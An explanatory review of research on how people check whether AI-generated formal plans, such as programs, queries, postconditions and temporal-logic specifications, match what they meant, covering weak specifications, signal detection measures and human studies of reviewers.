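# How users check that an AI's formal plan matches what they meant

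## What does it mean for a formal plan to match what someone meant?

Many computer systems now let people describe what they want in ordinary language. An AI system turns the description into a formal plan, which is something a machine can run or check, such as a program, a database query, an automation rule, a logical specification, or a list of actions for a software agent. The person's intent is what they want to happen, including in cases they never mentioned and some they never thought of. An intent mismatch occurs when the formal plan allows or does something the person did not want, or rules out something they did want.

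Take the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates", which Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses to show how small the gap can look. For the list [1,2,3,2,4], one reading keeps a single copy of each number and returns [1,2,3,4]. On another reading, any number that occurs more than once should go altogether, and the answer is [1,3,4]. Each reading is a one-line program in Python:

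```python
def keep_one_copy(numbers):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))

def drop_repeated(numbers):
    return [x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1]
```

Language models typically produce the first. Neither program has a bug in the usual sense, and on a list without repeats they give identical answers, so a user who tries [5,6,7] learns nothing about which one they have. A postcondition, meaning a condition that the output must satisfy when the program finishes, does separate them:

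```python
# nothing in the result may occur twice in the input
for n in result:
    assert numbers.count(n) == 1
# everything that occurs once in the input must be in the result
for n in numbers:
    if numbers.count(n) == 1:
        assert n in result
```

The output [1,2,3,4] fails the first check because 2 occurs twice in the input. The output [1,3,4] passes both checks. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) reports that GPT-4 misread this task in a benchmark. The benchmark's creators wanted all copies of any repeated number removed, but GPT-4 wrote a specification for keeping one copy.

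Formal plans come in many notations besides Python.

| Form | Example | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Database query (SQL) | `SELECT DISTINCT n FROM numbers` | List each number once |
| Trigger-action rule | IF motion in hall AND time after 22:00 THEN hall light on | Light the hall when someone walks through it late |
| Temporal-logic formula | G (request → F reply) | At all times, a reply follows every request sooner or later |
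| Agent's step list | On all servers: (1) install Apache, (2) start Apache | Set up a web server on each machine |

The SQL query makes the same choice as the first Python program. It would make the other choice if it ended with `GROUP BY n HAVING COUNT(*) = 1` instead of using `DISTINCT`. The step list follows an example in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which uses Ansible, a tool that configures servers by running such lists of tasks. Some formal plans are specifications, which state what a system must do but not how. The temporal formula and the postcondition above are specifications, and so is a single test case, though a very small one.

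### Why a proof does not settle the matter

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that the specification expresses what the person meant. The software engineer Barry Boehm described the difference in 1984 as building the product right versus building the right product. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) point out in *claimcheck* that a verifier only checks the system against its specification.

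Tests cover finitely many inputs, runtime checks cover every run that takes place, and a proof covers all possible inputs. All three take the specification as given. Amster and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a sorting specification that requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list provably meets this specification, since nothing in an empty list is out of order.

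Real systems have failed in this way. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from IronFleet, a distributed system with a machine-checked proof. Its specification did not require the system to execute each request exactly once, although the code did so. Another research team disabled the code that discards repeated requests, and the system still passed verification. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a similar fault in security software written by AI coding agents. One routine in their version of the encryption scheme FrodoKEM packed two bits into each coefficient, which is correct only for the smallest variant. Every proof that the code was free of run-time errors succeeded, and only tests with known answers for the larger variants exposed the fault.

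A better prover would not help check that a formal plan matches what the user meant, because what the user meant is not a formal object. Councilman and colleagues define $\mathcal{U}$ as the set of programs that would satisfy the user. A program is correct if and only if it belongs to $\mathcal{U}$, but no computation can test membership, since only the user knows what is in the set, and the user may not be able to read the programs. A formal specification defines a second set, the programs that satisfy it, and a machine can test membership in that set. If the user's description is reasonably accurate and the specification captures it reasonably well, the second set should contain all of $\mathcal{U}$ and probably other programs too, and only the user can say whether the extra programs matter.

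When an AI writes both the code and its specification, the specification can repeat a mistake in the code, and a proof then certifies that mistake. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), models wrote specifications for faulty code. When the verifier accepted the fault, the specification had more often repeated the code's mistake than been too loose to exclude it. In one set of tasks, GPT-5.4-mini produced 17 specifications that repeated the mistake and 12 that were too loose. In another, it produced 21 and 13.

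In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected automation to make proofs easy to produce, so that the difficulty would lie in checking whether the proved properties are the ones people cared about. He considered this progress because a specification is much easier to write than a proof, and he thought the risk of losing something in translation was manageable. Counts of faulty specifications so far are less reassuring. Amster and colleagues cite a benchmark for verified code whose creators manually reviewed their own specifications and found about a tenth too weak and a further sixth badly translated from the task. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,936 specifications that a verifier had accepted, from two older rule-based tools and six language models, and found that 22.7% had no postcondition, which means they passed because they contained almost nothing to violate.

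### How plans go wrong

The simplest mismatch is a wrong condition. Councilman and colleagues asked models for Ansible code to set an environment variable, which means replacing a line of the form `key=value` in a file. The search pattern should match lines that begin with `key=`, but some generated code matched lines that begin with `key`, so it could also overwrite an unrelated variable named `keys`. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists similar errors in logical specifications: "if Q then P" in place of "if P then Q", or "some" in place of "every".

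Other specifications are too weak. Silva and colleagues found a weak specification for a method that computes the fewest rungs to add to a ladder so that no step exceeds a given distance. It required only that the answer not be negative. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the right answer is 462, but a program that always returns 0 also satisfies the specification.

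A specification can also be too strong, or too strong in one part and too weak in another. Misu and colleagues show a model's specification for a method that swaps the case of a letter and leaves every other character unchanged. Its precondition, the condition that an input must meet before the method runs, is too strong because it excludes "+" and "~", which the method handles correctly. Its postcondition is too weak because it requires only some capital letter, so the method could turn "a" into "Q". Overly strong postconditions may be the less common fault. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) compared 110 generated specifications with manual solutions and found one postcondition that was too strong and three preconditions that were too weak, though test cases had helped filter out weak postconditions.

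In the duplicates example, the request had two readings and the system chose one without mentioning it, though nothing is wrong with the plan itself. Ordinary language often leaves such choices open. "Create a file at /some/path", another example from Councilman and colleagues, doesn't specify the contents, owner or permissions, so any program that creates the file must settle all three. The user may have had a definite view about some of them.

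Sometimes the user has no view yet. One task in HumanEval, a collection of small programming problems, is to decide whether a word or any of its rotations occurs inside another word, and the task description does not cover an empty second word. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, collected 22 valid formalizations of this task from one model. The largest group of equivalent formalizations, with 13 members, required the answer "true" for the empty word, and a group of two required "false". Both answers are defensible. Dai and colleagues define intent as the set of behaviours the user has in mind. That definition works for an ambiguous phrase but fits less well here, because the user may have nothing in mind until somebody raises the case, and the answer may then change what the user wants elsewhere.

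### Soundness and completeness

The terms "sound" and "complete" make "too strong" and "too weak" precise. Let $I$ be the set of input-output pairs that the user would accept and $S$ the set that the specification permits. The specification is sound if $I \subseteq S$, so that it accepts all correct behaviour. It is complete if $S \subseteq I$, so that it rejects all incorrect behaviour. It matches the intent exactly only if it is both. A specification that permits everything is trivially sound, and one that permits nothing is trivially complete. These definitions follow Lahiri. Dai and colleagues swap the two terms, so a specification that is sound but incomplete in Lahiri's usage is complete but unsound in theirs.

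For the user who wanted [1,3,4], the postcondition above is sound but not complete. It also permits [1,1,3,4], because it constrains which numbers appear but not how often. It permits [4,3,1] too, which is an error only if the user cares about order. Software can estimate soundness and completeness from test cases, but someone still has to confirm that the expected outputs are correct.

Checking a specification's strength needs no user, but strength is a different property from matching the intent, so it cannot replace completeness. Silva and colleagues call a specification strong if it permits exactly one output for every allowed input, and weak if it permits more than one for some input. A machine can often prove which kind a specification is, and by their count 3,323 of 3,910 verified methods from two benchmarks had weak specifications. An exact description of `keep_one_copy` is strong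 but wrong for the user who wanted [1,3,4], while a weak specification may be exactly right for someone who does not mind the order. The ladder specification is bad because of what it allows, and judging that requires some idea of what ladders are for.

### Measuring whether people notice

If only the user can validate a plan, it matters how well users do it. Accuracy, the share of plans that a person judges correctly, is a very misleading measure when most plans are correct. Suppose 900 of 1,000 plans are correct, and a reviewer approves 90% of the 1,000 at random without reading any. On average, the reviewer approves 810 correct plans and rejects 10 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 82%, but also approves 90 of the 100 wrong plans.

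Two separate rates give a truer picture. The detection rate is the share of wrong plans that a person recognises as wrong. The false alarm rate is the share of correct plans that the person wrongly rejects. Compare that reviewer with two others, equally hypothetical:

| Reviewer | Accuracy | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Wrong plans among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 90% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
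| Approves 90% without reading | 82% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Reads, rejects 55 wrong and 135 correct plans | 82% | 55% | 15% | 5.6% |

The reviewer who does nothing has the highest accuracy. The other two are equally accurate, although one nearly halves the share of errors among approved plans and the other doesn't change it.

Psychologists met this problem long ago in memory and perception experiments, and their answer is signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two kinds of item apart from the readiness to give one answer over the other. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who supervise AI outputs. In its simplest form the ability is

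$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F),$$

where $H$ is the detection rate, $F$ the false alarm rate, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. The reviewer who approves 90% blindly has a $d'$ of zero, because the two rates are equal. The one who reads scores about 1.2. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives two people in a memory test, one with 84% correct answers and one with 74%, whose rates both work out to a $d'$ of about 2. They discriminate equally well, and the second simply says "yes" more freely.

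A study must therefore show people both wrong plans and correct ones. If every plan is wrong, a participant who rejects everything gets a perfect score. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) says that a test that scores only hits "rewards suspicion". The opposite habit, affirmation bias, is a tendency to judge a plan valid whether or not it is. It lowers both the detection rate and the false alarm rate.

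Reviewers can be right to lean towards approving plans. The best threshold for rejecting a plan depends on the odds that it is correct, multiplied by the ratio of the stakes in judging correct plans properly to those in judging wrong ones properly. If nine plans are correct for every wrong one and the stakes are equal, a reviewer should reject a plan only when the evidence is at least nine times more likely to come from a wrong plan than from a correct one. If the stakes are nine times higher for wrong plans, the evidence need only be at least as likely to come from a wrong plan as from a correct one. Reviewers may therefore miss many wrong plans because they can't recognise them or because they use a threshold suited to different stakes, and these problems need different remedies.

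Studies also differ in what they count as detection. A person can notice that something is wrong, locate the fault, and repair it. Someone who sees [1,2,3,4] and objects to the 2 has noticed the error. To locate it, they must know that `dict.fromkeys` keeps one copy of each number, and to repair it, they must write the other line or tell the AI system to. Many studies record only the repair. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, for instance, counts an error as a hit when the candidate corrects it, so a person who objects to the 2 but cannot say what to change scores the same as one who saw nothing. Recording only repairs can also overstate detection, because a person who routinely asks the AI for a second attempt may get the right program without noticing an error.

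## Can people judge a formal specification by reading it?

The most direct way to validate a specification is to read it. Researchers working on robots and other autonomous systems have often recommended logical specifications because, they say, people can understand them. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, looked for evidence behind this claim. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal-logic specifications interpretable or used them for that reason. Three cited relevant social science, and none had asked anyone other than its own authors to interpret a specification.

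Siu and colleagues then ran such a test themselves, using signal temporal logic. This logic describes how measured quantities, such as a distance, may change over time. Its two main operators are G ("globally", or always) and F ("finally", or eventually), each with a time interval attached. Suppose a robot on a grid must reach a goal within 30 steps and must never come within one square of a red player. A suitable specification is

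$$G_{[0,30]}(d_{\text{red}} > 1) \;\wedge\; F_{[0,30]}(d_{\text{goal}} < 1).$$

Read aloud, the specification is "At every step from 0 to 30, the nearest red player is more than one square away, and at some step from 0 to 30, the robot is at the goal." Changing the first interval to [0,20] makes it too weak, because it then permits a route that passes right beside a red player at step 25 and reaches the goal at step 28. It still permits every route the original did, all of which win.

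### Two capture-the-flag experiments

Siu and colleagues showed 62 adults a series of maps, each with a specification for a blue team's movements. To win, blue had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who stood still. Participants had to decide whether blue would win on every route that satisfied the specification. They could answer that the specification was valid, invalid because no route could satisfy it, or invalid because it allowed blue to lose. After a tutorial with practice questions, each person judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60, half of them valid. Each correct answer earned 67 cents.

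The average score was 13.6 out of 30, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing evenly among the three answers would give 33%. Answering "valid" every time would have given about 50%, slightly more than the average participant scored.

Participants did much better on valid specifications than on invalid ones. When the specification was valid, they were right more often than wrong, with a large effect size (Cohen's d = 0.82, a difference of 0.82 standard deviations). When it allowed blue to lose, they were wrong more often than right, with an even larger effect (d = −1.12). Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias. Leaning towards approval makes sense when most specifications are valid, but here half were invalid and every correct answer paid the same, although participants did not know the proportion. The scoring exaggerates the problem a little, because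 participants who rejected an invalid specification in the belief that no route could satisfy it got no credit.

The researchers showed each specification as a raw formula, as indented English text with the symbols put into words, or as a decision tree. Participants preferred the text, but contrary to the researchers' expectations, format had no significant effect on accuracy. The number of symbols and the depth of nesting had no significant effect either. Unfamiliar notation therefore cannot explain most of the errors, since people also made them without notation to decipher.

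Participants who were more familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems, tended to score higher, but the correlation was modest (0.28). The 13 who rated themselves as familiar with the field were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The other 49 were slightly less confident when wrong, but the difference was too small to be useful (d = 0.12). A team could not safely use an expert's confidence to decide which specifications need a second look.

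*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that also involved Siu, tested whether people would do better if they had to work with a specification instead of just reading it. The study had 55 participants and used a simpler game, with the same winning conditions as the robot example above. Each person made ten judgements of "valid" or "invalid". A control group answered as before. A second group had to draw three permitted routes that won before answering "valid", or one permitted route that lost before answering "invalid". A third group did the same with software that rejected any route that broke the specification.

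Accuracy was 62% in the control group, 66% in the group that drew routes, and 67% in the group that drew routes with feedback. The differences were not significant (p = 0.453). Drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent, from 20 minutes to 36 without feedback and 40 with it. With about 14 people per group in the analysis and a spread of around 15 points within each group, the study could easily have missed a ten-point improvement. Still, people who drew routes were wrong about a third of the time, so drawing a few routes did not make them reliable.

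Drawing routes can even mislead people. Someone exploring the faulty specification with the interval [0,20] will probably draw sensible routes that head for the goal and stay well clear of red. These all satisfy the specification and win, so after three of them the person answers "valid". But a specification is valid only if every permitted route wins. A few winning routes cannot establish that, though one permitted route that loses is enough to show that the specification is invalid.

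The data fit this account. People who drew routes that satisfied the specification were more likely to judge it correctly if it was valid and wrongly if it was invalid. They could understand the constraints well enough to obey them and still miss what else the constraints allowed. People who correctly rejected a specification more often drew routes that broke it, so some may have reached the right answer through a counterexample that the specification ruled out. Without feedback, 34% of the routes broke the specification. One participant found a better approach by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught.

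The scores of 45% and 65% in the two experiments can't be compared directly, because the first experiment offered three answer options and the second offered two. Random guessing would score 33% in the first and 50% in the second. If people either know an answer or guess at random, they knew about 18% of the answers in the first experiment and 30% in the second. This correction is crude, because people who guess seem to favour "valid". Hurley and colleagues also excluded eight participants who had given up, using criteria they chose after seeing the data, such as spending less than a minute per question in the control group. The two experiments used different games and specifications, too.

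The affirmation bias did not clearly reappear in the second experiment, where a specification's validity did not significantly predict whether people judged it correctly. Excluding the people who had given up may have removed many careless approvals. The route-drawing groups also had to produce three routes to approve a specification but only one to reject it, which may have pushed some people towards rejection. Or the bias may have been present but too small to detect in this sample. The first experiment remains good evidence that people can be strongly biased towards approval, but the size of the bias evidently depends on the task.

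### Objections to the experiments

One objection is that grid games are artificial. Participants had no experience with the system, no sense of how often its specifications were wrong, and nothing to lose beyond a small payment. Siu and colleagues accept this and decline to predict real-world performance from their results. Hurley and colleagues say they needed a goal simple enough for every specification to have an objectively correct answer. They add that if people struggle to validate such a simple goal, they are likely to do worse with harder ones.

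That reply is plausible but incomplete. Neither experiment found significantly more errors with more complex specifications, at least within the narrow range tested, so it isn't obvious that more realistic specifications are harder to judge. A warehouse manager checking a rule for robots may also know exactly which situations cause trouble. But the participants were given a clear and complete statement of intent, while the manager may have to work out what they want as they read.

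Hurley and colleagues concede that one session may be too short, and they recommend studies with several sessions. Most of the classroom research that found strong benefits from active learning followed students for a semester or longer, and single-session studies have produced mixed results.

Many of the participants were also complete novices, who presumably would not approve a robot's specification in practice. Siu and colleagues respond that most people who use robots will have no training in formal methods, so novices are the right people to test if ordinary users will be validating specifications. Hurley and colleagues point to the earlier result that expertise raised confidence a lot and accuracy only a little. But that result comes from only 13 people. Hurley and colleagues' own study found no significant effect of expertise, and only seven of its participants rated their familiarity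 above the midpoint of the scale. Studies of trained readers provide better evidence of the mistakes experts make.

### What trained readers get wrong

Linear temporal logic is an older relative of signal temporal logic. It has the same "always" and "eventually" but no numerical time intervals, and it also has X ("in the next state") and U ("until"). Signal temporal logic has an "until" as well, but Hurley and colleagues left it out of their experiment for simplicity. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studies how people misread linear temporal logic. The work began after two of the researchers attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker made a mistake when introducing the logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience, who had some knowledge of the subject, noticed it.

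In an earlier study, students and researchers translated short formulas about three coloured lights into English, and English sentences into formulas. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, put similar questions to new groups, including researchers connected with a specialist symposium, who also answered questions about a version of linear temporal logic for sequences that end.

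| Group | Formulas described wrongly | Formulas written wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Logic students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| Logic students thinking aloud, 2022 | 24% | 47% |
| Symposium researchers, 2023 | 20% | 34% |
| Engineering students with only a textbook chapter, 2022 | 48% | 66% |

The questions varied, so small differences between rows mean little. But people in every group were better at reading formulas than writing them, which is mildly encouraging for having an AI write the formula and a person check it. Still, the formulas were only one line long, and specialists misdescribed about one in five.

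In many of the errors, people read a formula as the more sensible thing its author might have meant. For example, G (request → F reply) means that every request eventually gets a reply. Without the G ("always"), the formula covers only a request made at the first moment, but readers often assume it covers every request. Another formula requires every state with a red light on to be followed by one with it off and then one with it on. Several people described this as a light that blinks forever, but a light that never comes on also satisfies the formula.

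Even researchers have trouble with "until". *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "not(cookie) until homework-done". A parent would take this to forbid cookies before the homework is finished. In linear temporal logic, it also requires the homework to be finished eventually, so a child who never does it breaks the rule even without eating a cookie. Half of the students in the 2021 survey overlooked this requirement when translating formulas into English. Some people mistakenly think the first condition must stop holding when the second begins, which would require the child to eat a cookie on finishing the homework.

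Greenman and colleagues also asked participants whether a particular sequence of lights satisfied a formula. This is easier than validating a specification because participants need to consider only one sequence, not all the permitted ones. Siu and colleagues reanalysed those answers and found signs of the same tendency to approve. Participants generally did well, but in one group correct answers did not significantly outnumber wrong ones when the sequence violated the formula.

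Research on Z, a notation that describes a system's states and operations with set theory and logic, points to similar problems. *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications* (Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, 1998) reports a test of 120 people who had training in logical deduction and had used Z for an average of 4.6 years. In one task, a reactor's specification stated that if the coolant temperature exceeds the maximum, the reported status is not "OK". Participants were told that the status was not "OK" and asked what followed about the temperature. Nothing follows, because the specification allows other causes.

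In the experiment on such if-then statements, 98% of answers were correct when people only had to apply the rule forwards, from "if" to "then". On the trick questions, up to 45% of people drew a conclusion that did not follow. People did better with realistic content (90% correct) than with abstract shapes and colours (79%), but in the other experiments they often did better with the abstract versions.

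Expertise mattered more in these tasks than in the capture-the-flag games. It was the strongest predictor in the statistical model that Vinter and colleagues fitted to the if-then results, and the wording of the specification also made a large difference. In their example, a missile system has the rule "if the current position differs from the target, report a miss". A reader who knows that the report was a hit must reason backwards to conclude that the positions match. The predicted failure rate is about 4% for experts and about 21% for novices. If the rule is reworded as "if the report is a hit, the positions match", which is logically equivalent here, the rates fall to 0.5% and 3%. These are rough estimates, because the model explains only 18% of the variation in answers.

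In *Formal Specification Comprehension*, Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014) concluded, contrary to Vinter and colleagues, that readers widely understand if-then statements. They tested 25 students near the end of a course on Z, who answered 83% of questions about single if-then statements correctly, and 66% when one such statement sat inside another. Siu and colleagues object that these were students in the middle of a formal-methods course, and that their best score, 89%, was for recognising symbols. The two Z studies disagree less than they appear to, since both found that trained readers get most simple if-then questions right and a substantial minority wrong. Whether that counts as "widely understood" depends on what the specification controls.

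The students' lowest score was 63%, on operations that leave part of the result open. In Z, if an operation may change the state, any variable its description does not mention may take any value, whereas in a typical program an unmentioned variable keeps its value. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer suspect that the students read the specifications as if they were programs. Some students studied by Greenman and colleagues likewise wrote temporal formulas as though lights stayed as they were unless a formula changed them. This habit is particularly bad for validation, because a reader who assumes that anything unmentioned stays the same will not notice that a specification is too weak.

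### Specifications written by AI

The people in these experiments read specifications that researchers or other participants had written. Some recent work uses AI-written specifications, but much of it doesn't measure whether people detect errors. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 participants rated specifications of C code from 1 to 5 for how well they captured the intended functions. High ratings are hard to interpret if readers tend to approve what they read. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* reports that seven master's students completed more tasks, and completed them faster, when a tool helped them write specifications in Dafny, a language for verified programs. The verifier and prepared tests checked the results, so the students' own judgement played little part in the assessment.

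*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether 86 Python programmers could detect incorrect postconditions. The programmers saw a series of short functions, each with a description and a postcondition written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Assuming the function itself was right, they had to say whether the postcondition correctly described its behaviour. Each person judged ten postconditions, half of them correct.

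One of the functions returns the sorted, unique elements that two lists have in common. An incorrect postcondition for it was

```python
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
    if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

For the lists [1,1,2] and [1,4], the function correctly returns [1]. The postcondition takes every suitable value from the first list, including both copies of 1, so it compares [1] with [1,1] and fails. The expression `ret.count(value) == 1` counts copies in the result, not in the first list, although it looks as if it handles duplicates.

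The programmers accepted 74% of the correct postconditions and rejected 49% of the incorrect ones. This gives a $d'$ of about 0.6, which means they could tell the two apart to some extent. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both kinds. Comments explaining the postconditions did not improve their judgments overall.

"Incorrect" in this study means that the postcondition is too strong and rejects some correct output. Running the code would expose many of these faults, because the assertion would fail on correct output. A postcondition that accepts wrong outputs causes no such failure, and the study counted it as correct. Participants separately rated how completely each postcondition captured the function's behaviour, and Kaufman and colleagues compared these ratings with a measure of how many deliberately introduced bugs the postcondition could catch. The correlation was significant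 but only 0.18. They take this as a sign that developers can tell stronger specifications from weaker ones, but the evidence is slight, and a reviewer who relied on such impressions would often accept a specification that rules out very little.

In a second study, ten developers thought aloud as they worked, and they often compared the postcondition with the documentation clause by clause. This works when a clause is missing or plainly contradicts the description. It works less well on the example above, where each clause seems to match a phrase in the description and the error appears only when someone tries a list with a repeated element.

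## How often do reviewers catch mistakes in code and spreadsheets?

More people can read a spreadsheet formula or a page of program code than a temporal-logic specification, so reviewers might do better with formulas and code. Researchers usually test how well reviewers do by giving them a file with known errors and counting how many they find. A detection rate is harder to calculate from field data because nobody knows how many errors the reviewers missed.

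### Inspecting spreadsheets

In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) gave 60 information systems students a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. The students used code inspection, a software engineering method in which reviewers examine every line of code, or in this case every cell. They first worked alone, then went through the spreadsheet again in groups of three. Individuals found 63% of the errors, and groups found 83%.

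No group found an error that all its members had missed when working alone, and one group missed an error that a member had found alone. The meeting may therefore be unnecessary. In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008), students worked only alone, and the researchers then combined the results of every possible trio. The average trio would have corrected 81% of the errors.

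If all eight errors had been equally hard to find, groups of three should have found about 95% of them, because three people who each have a 63% chance of finding an error will all miss it about 5% of the time ($0.37^3$). The groups found fewer, which suggests that some errors are hard for almost everyone. Suppose that each student has an 80% chance of finding each of six errors and a 12% chance of finding each of the other two. On average, individuals would then find 63% of the errors and groups of three would find 82%, close to the real results. Even ten such students would all miss a given hard error 28% of the time.

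Panko (2008), in *Thinking is Bad*, gives rough detection rates for different kinds of error, based on several studies of spreadsheet development and testing:

| Kind of error | Example | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Mistyping a number or pointing to the wrong cell | 85–99% |
| Formula error | Using the wrong calculation, or expressing the right one wrongly | 40–60% |
| Modelling error | Leaving something out, or working from wrong requirements | About 0% |

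*Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) reports detection rates near 90% only for typing and pointing errors in short formulas. Even these errors are hard to find in long formulas.

Many intent mismatches are modelling errors. If a household budget has no row for insurance, every cell in it may be correct, and checking each cell won't reveal the omission. The 0% figure is surely too low as a general rule, since people do sometimes notice a missing row. But the order of the three categories is plausible, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to validate a plan by inspecting it.

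Experience with spreadsheets does not seem to help much. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) describes two experiments by Galletta and colleagues in which experienced spreadsheet users found no more errors than inexperienced ones. Certified accountants did slightly better than business students, perhaps because they knew more about what the figures should mean.

People also overestimate their accuracy. Panko's students were overconfident when they inspected alone, and Panko describes a similar result for people who build spreadsheets. The builders' median estimate of the chance that they had made an error was 10%, but 86% had made one. When a class was asked who was in the 14% without errors, well over half raised their hands. Someone this confident may only glance at the results to see whether they look reasonable, a check that Panko describes as popular but ineffective.

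### Reading code against a specification

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, compared reading code with testing it. Their participants were 42 students and 32 professional programmers from NASA and one of its contractors. Each person checked three short programs, using a different method for each. The study used four programs with a total of 34 faults, many of which the original programmers had made.

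Code readers worked out what each small block did, combined these descriptions into an account of the whole program, and compared that account with the specification. Functional testers chose test inputs from the specification and ran the program on them. Structural testers studied the code and chose inputs that would run every statement at least once. They received the specification only after running their tests, to judge the outputs.

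In one study, people found an average of 50% of the faults in a program. Professionals found 5.1 faults per program by reading the code, compared with 4.5 by functional testing and 3.3 by structural testing. Students did not do better by reading, and testing did better than reading in later replications, so the ranking of the methods is unsettled. The study counted the faults people found but not their false reports, so it doesn't show how well they could tell faulty code from correct code.

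The professionals thought they had found 75% of the faults, but they had found 50%. Code readers judged their own performance best, with a correlation of 0.79 between their estimates and their results, perhaps because people who have read a program closely know which parts they didn't understand. Among functional testers there was no correlation.

Basili and Selby also separated faults caused by missing code from faults caused by incorrect code. Their plotting program had both kinds, since it left out points with negative y-values and mislabeled its axes.

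| Method | When people saw the specification | Missing code found | Wrong code found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code reading | From the start | 56% | 54% |
| Functional testing | From the start | 61% | 54% |
| Structural testing | After running the tests | 39% | 44% |

Readers with a specification found missing code about as often as wrong code, unlike in Panko's results, where the detection rate for omissions was near zero. A written requirement gives readers something to look for, so they can notice when no part of the program meets it. Structural testers chose their tests from the existing code, without a specification to show them what was missing. In 44% of cases they found none of the missing code. Panko's modelling errors also include wrong requirements, which readers cannot detect by checking a program against those requirements. Basili and Selby excluded such errors from their study and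 treated the specifications as correct.

Panko puts the detection rate for individual software inspectors at 40–60%, while *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) puts it at 20–40%. Both report that the rate drops when people rush or work too long. The 2016 paper recommends reviewing no more than about 100 lines of code an hour.

### Why the code alone is not enough

One fault in Basili and Selby's database program concerned the index of publication titles. The program was supposed to index words of more than three letters, but it also included words of exactly three. In Python, the faulty line might be

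```python
keywords = [word for word in title.split() if len(word) >= 3]
```

This line would be correct if the request had been for words of at least three letters. A reviewer who sees only the line cannot tell which request was made, and so has no basis for rejecting it more often when it is wrong. For this line, the detection rate therefore equals the false alarm rate, and $d'$ is zero, regardless of the reviewer's skill.

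The same reviewer can still find many bugs. A program that crashes on an empty title or misspells an error message is wrong for almost any request. Names, comments and general knowledge also give clues to the code's purpose, so a reviewer may notice that a function called `average` returns a total. Mistakes are harder to catch when the code would be a sensible answer to a different request, which is often what an AI produces when it misreads a request. AI reviewers have this problem too. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), all five AI reviews of one function approved it even though it used the wrong interpolation method, because the convention that made the method wrong did not appear in the code.

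*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming course in which one student had to sort part of an array but asked an AI to reverse it, and the AI wrote code that did so. A reviewer who compared the code only with the student's request would have approved it. To find the mistake, the reviewer would have needed to check the code against the original task.

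The course had 917 students, and their AI-written code could fail in two ways. Sometimes the student's request caused the failure, as with the array. When the code was correct, the researchers' software usually planted a small bug in it. The students did not know which kind of failure they had, but they edited the code more often when the bug was planted and reworded the request more often when the request was at fault. Because hidden tests told them that something was wrong, the study shows how people repair mistakes but gives little evidence of whether they would have noticed them.

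### What helps reviewers

Some reviewers miss a problem because they aren't looking for it. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz and colleagues asked developers to review code that failed to check whether its input was safe to process. One version was open to SQL injection, a familiar attack in which someone types database commands into a field meant for ordinary text. The developers reviewed the code first without a hint and then with one.

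The visible attack pattern made the flaw much easier to find. The prompt helped too, but many developers still could not find the flaw without the familiar pattern, so inattention explains only some of the misses. A prompt like this could also lead people to reject more correct code. Reviewers of an AI's plan would rarely get such a specific hint, because whoever wrote it would have to suspect the misunderstanding already.

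Checklists, a more general form of prompt, help with complex reviews but may make people do worse on simple ones, according to *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of research on the subject. The survey found no review strategy that works best everywhere, but it found consistent benefits from extra documentation, such as diagrams of a program's structure. This fits the advantage that Basili and Selby's readers seem to have gained from a specification.

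In 2019, Spadini and colleagues tested whether reviewers should read a change's tests before its main code. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) reports that reviewers who read the tests first found the same share of defects in the main code and more in the tests. Reading tests first may matter more for validation than for ordinary bug-finding, because a test specifies the expected output for some input, and a wrong test may reflect a misunderstanding that is also in the code.

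The same review linked larger and more complex changes to worse reviewer performance. It also found that people with a larger working memory, the ability to keep several things in mind at once, were better at finding defects spread over several places. Splitting a change into smaller parts should therefore help, but it could make it harder to see a mismatch that arises from how the parts fit together.

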